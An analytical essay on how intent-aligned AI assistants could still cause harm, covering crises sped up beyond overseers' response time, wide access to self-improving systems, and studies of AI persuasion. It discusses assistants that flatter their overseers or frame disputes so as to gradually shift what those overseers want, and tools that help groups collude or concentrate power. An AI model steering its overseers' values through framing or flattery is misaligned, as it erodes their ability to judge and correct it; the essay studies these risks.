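AI assistants could speed up a crisis as well as the response to it. Suppose overseers need 16 hours of analysis and 8 hours of discussion, and have 30 hours before a dispute becomes irreversible. They finish with 6 hours to spare. If AI doubles the speed of both the analysis and the dispute, but the discussion still takes 8 hours, the overseers need 16 hours in total and have only 15. At ten times the original speed, they need 9.6 hours and have 3.

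Not every crisis would speed up in this way, since missiles and soldiers would still take time to travel. The danger is greatest when most of the actions are messages, cyberattacks or binding commitments.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that intent-aligned systems would pursue their owners' conflicting aims too quickly for any existing human process to resolve the conflicts. It also argues that no AI system could settle them, because the other parties would not accept its authority. The second claim seems too strong, because rivals could choose a mediator, though they would have to agree on one before the dispute began. Adding a mediator helped models more than any other change in *GT-HarmBench*.

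Widely available aligned AI could also be dangerous without a war between governments. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that systems able to improve themselves might spread until somebody used one to cause a disaster. If 50 groups had such a system and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in the first year would be about 40 per cent. Restricting access would reduce this risk but leave fewer people able to resist whoever kept control.

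Wide access to AI assistants helps defenders in some ways. In a discussion of Lizka's post, one commenter noted that checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than designing one that would. If most plans are visible, many people with ordinary assistants might expose a harmful plan made with a more capable assistant. Secret plans would be harder to catch, and tools that help people cooperate could also help them collude against everyone else. Defenders would then have to recognise the collusion and organise in time to stop it.

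### Advice that changes what overseers want

An intent-aligned assistant's advice could gradually change what its overseers want, so that they approve things they would once have refused, even though the assistant stays aligned throughout. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes this unintentional corruption of human preferences among the ways intent-aligned AI could still lead to conflict. For example, an adviser that always framed a dispute as a contest might make a minister more willing to threaten war without telling her anything false.

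Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that the complexity of their choices may overwhelm people who decide without AI, but that people who rely on it may be steered by whoever decides how to present the options. Koralus proposes AI that helps people seek the truth for themselves, with no central authority controlling how it frames their choices. Overseers in a hurry might find this frustrating, since having a discussion takes longer than reading a recommendation.

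AI can change people's minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted about two months. Follow-up work suggests that the model succeeded mainly by presenting relevant facts. These results are encouraging, but they concern beliefs that evidence can correct and do not show how months of advice would affect someone's values.

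They also cite a study in which persuasiveness rose only with the logarithm of a model's size. If that continued, each tenfold increase in size would add about the same amount of persuasiveness, so size alone would be unlikely to produce a sudden leap. Better training or detailed knowledge of a particular minister might matter more.

People might instead become too stubborn. If they learned that AI could argue well for anything, they might reject good advice along with bad. A government could then have an excellent assistant and gain no extra time to respond, because nobody believed its warnings.

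In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill favours AI that has some prosocial drives and helps users reflect on their own values, without promoting a particular moral view. Developers could also train assistants to disagree with their users more often. But an overseer may still prefer a flattering assistant, and a company may provide one to keep the overseer as a customer.

Overseers could write down in advance which actions they would refuse to take, and people who did not use the same assistant could compare this record with the overseers' later decisions. That might reveal a change of values before it led to something irreversible. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement, because an adviser is of little use to overseers who never change their minds.
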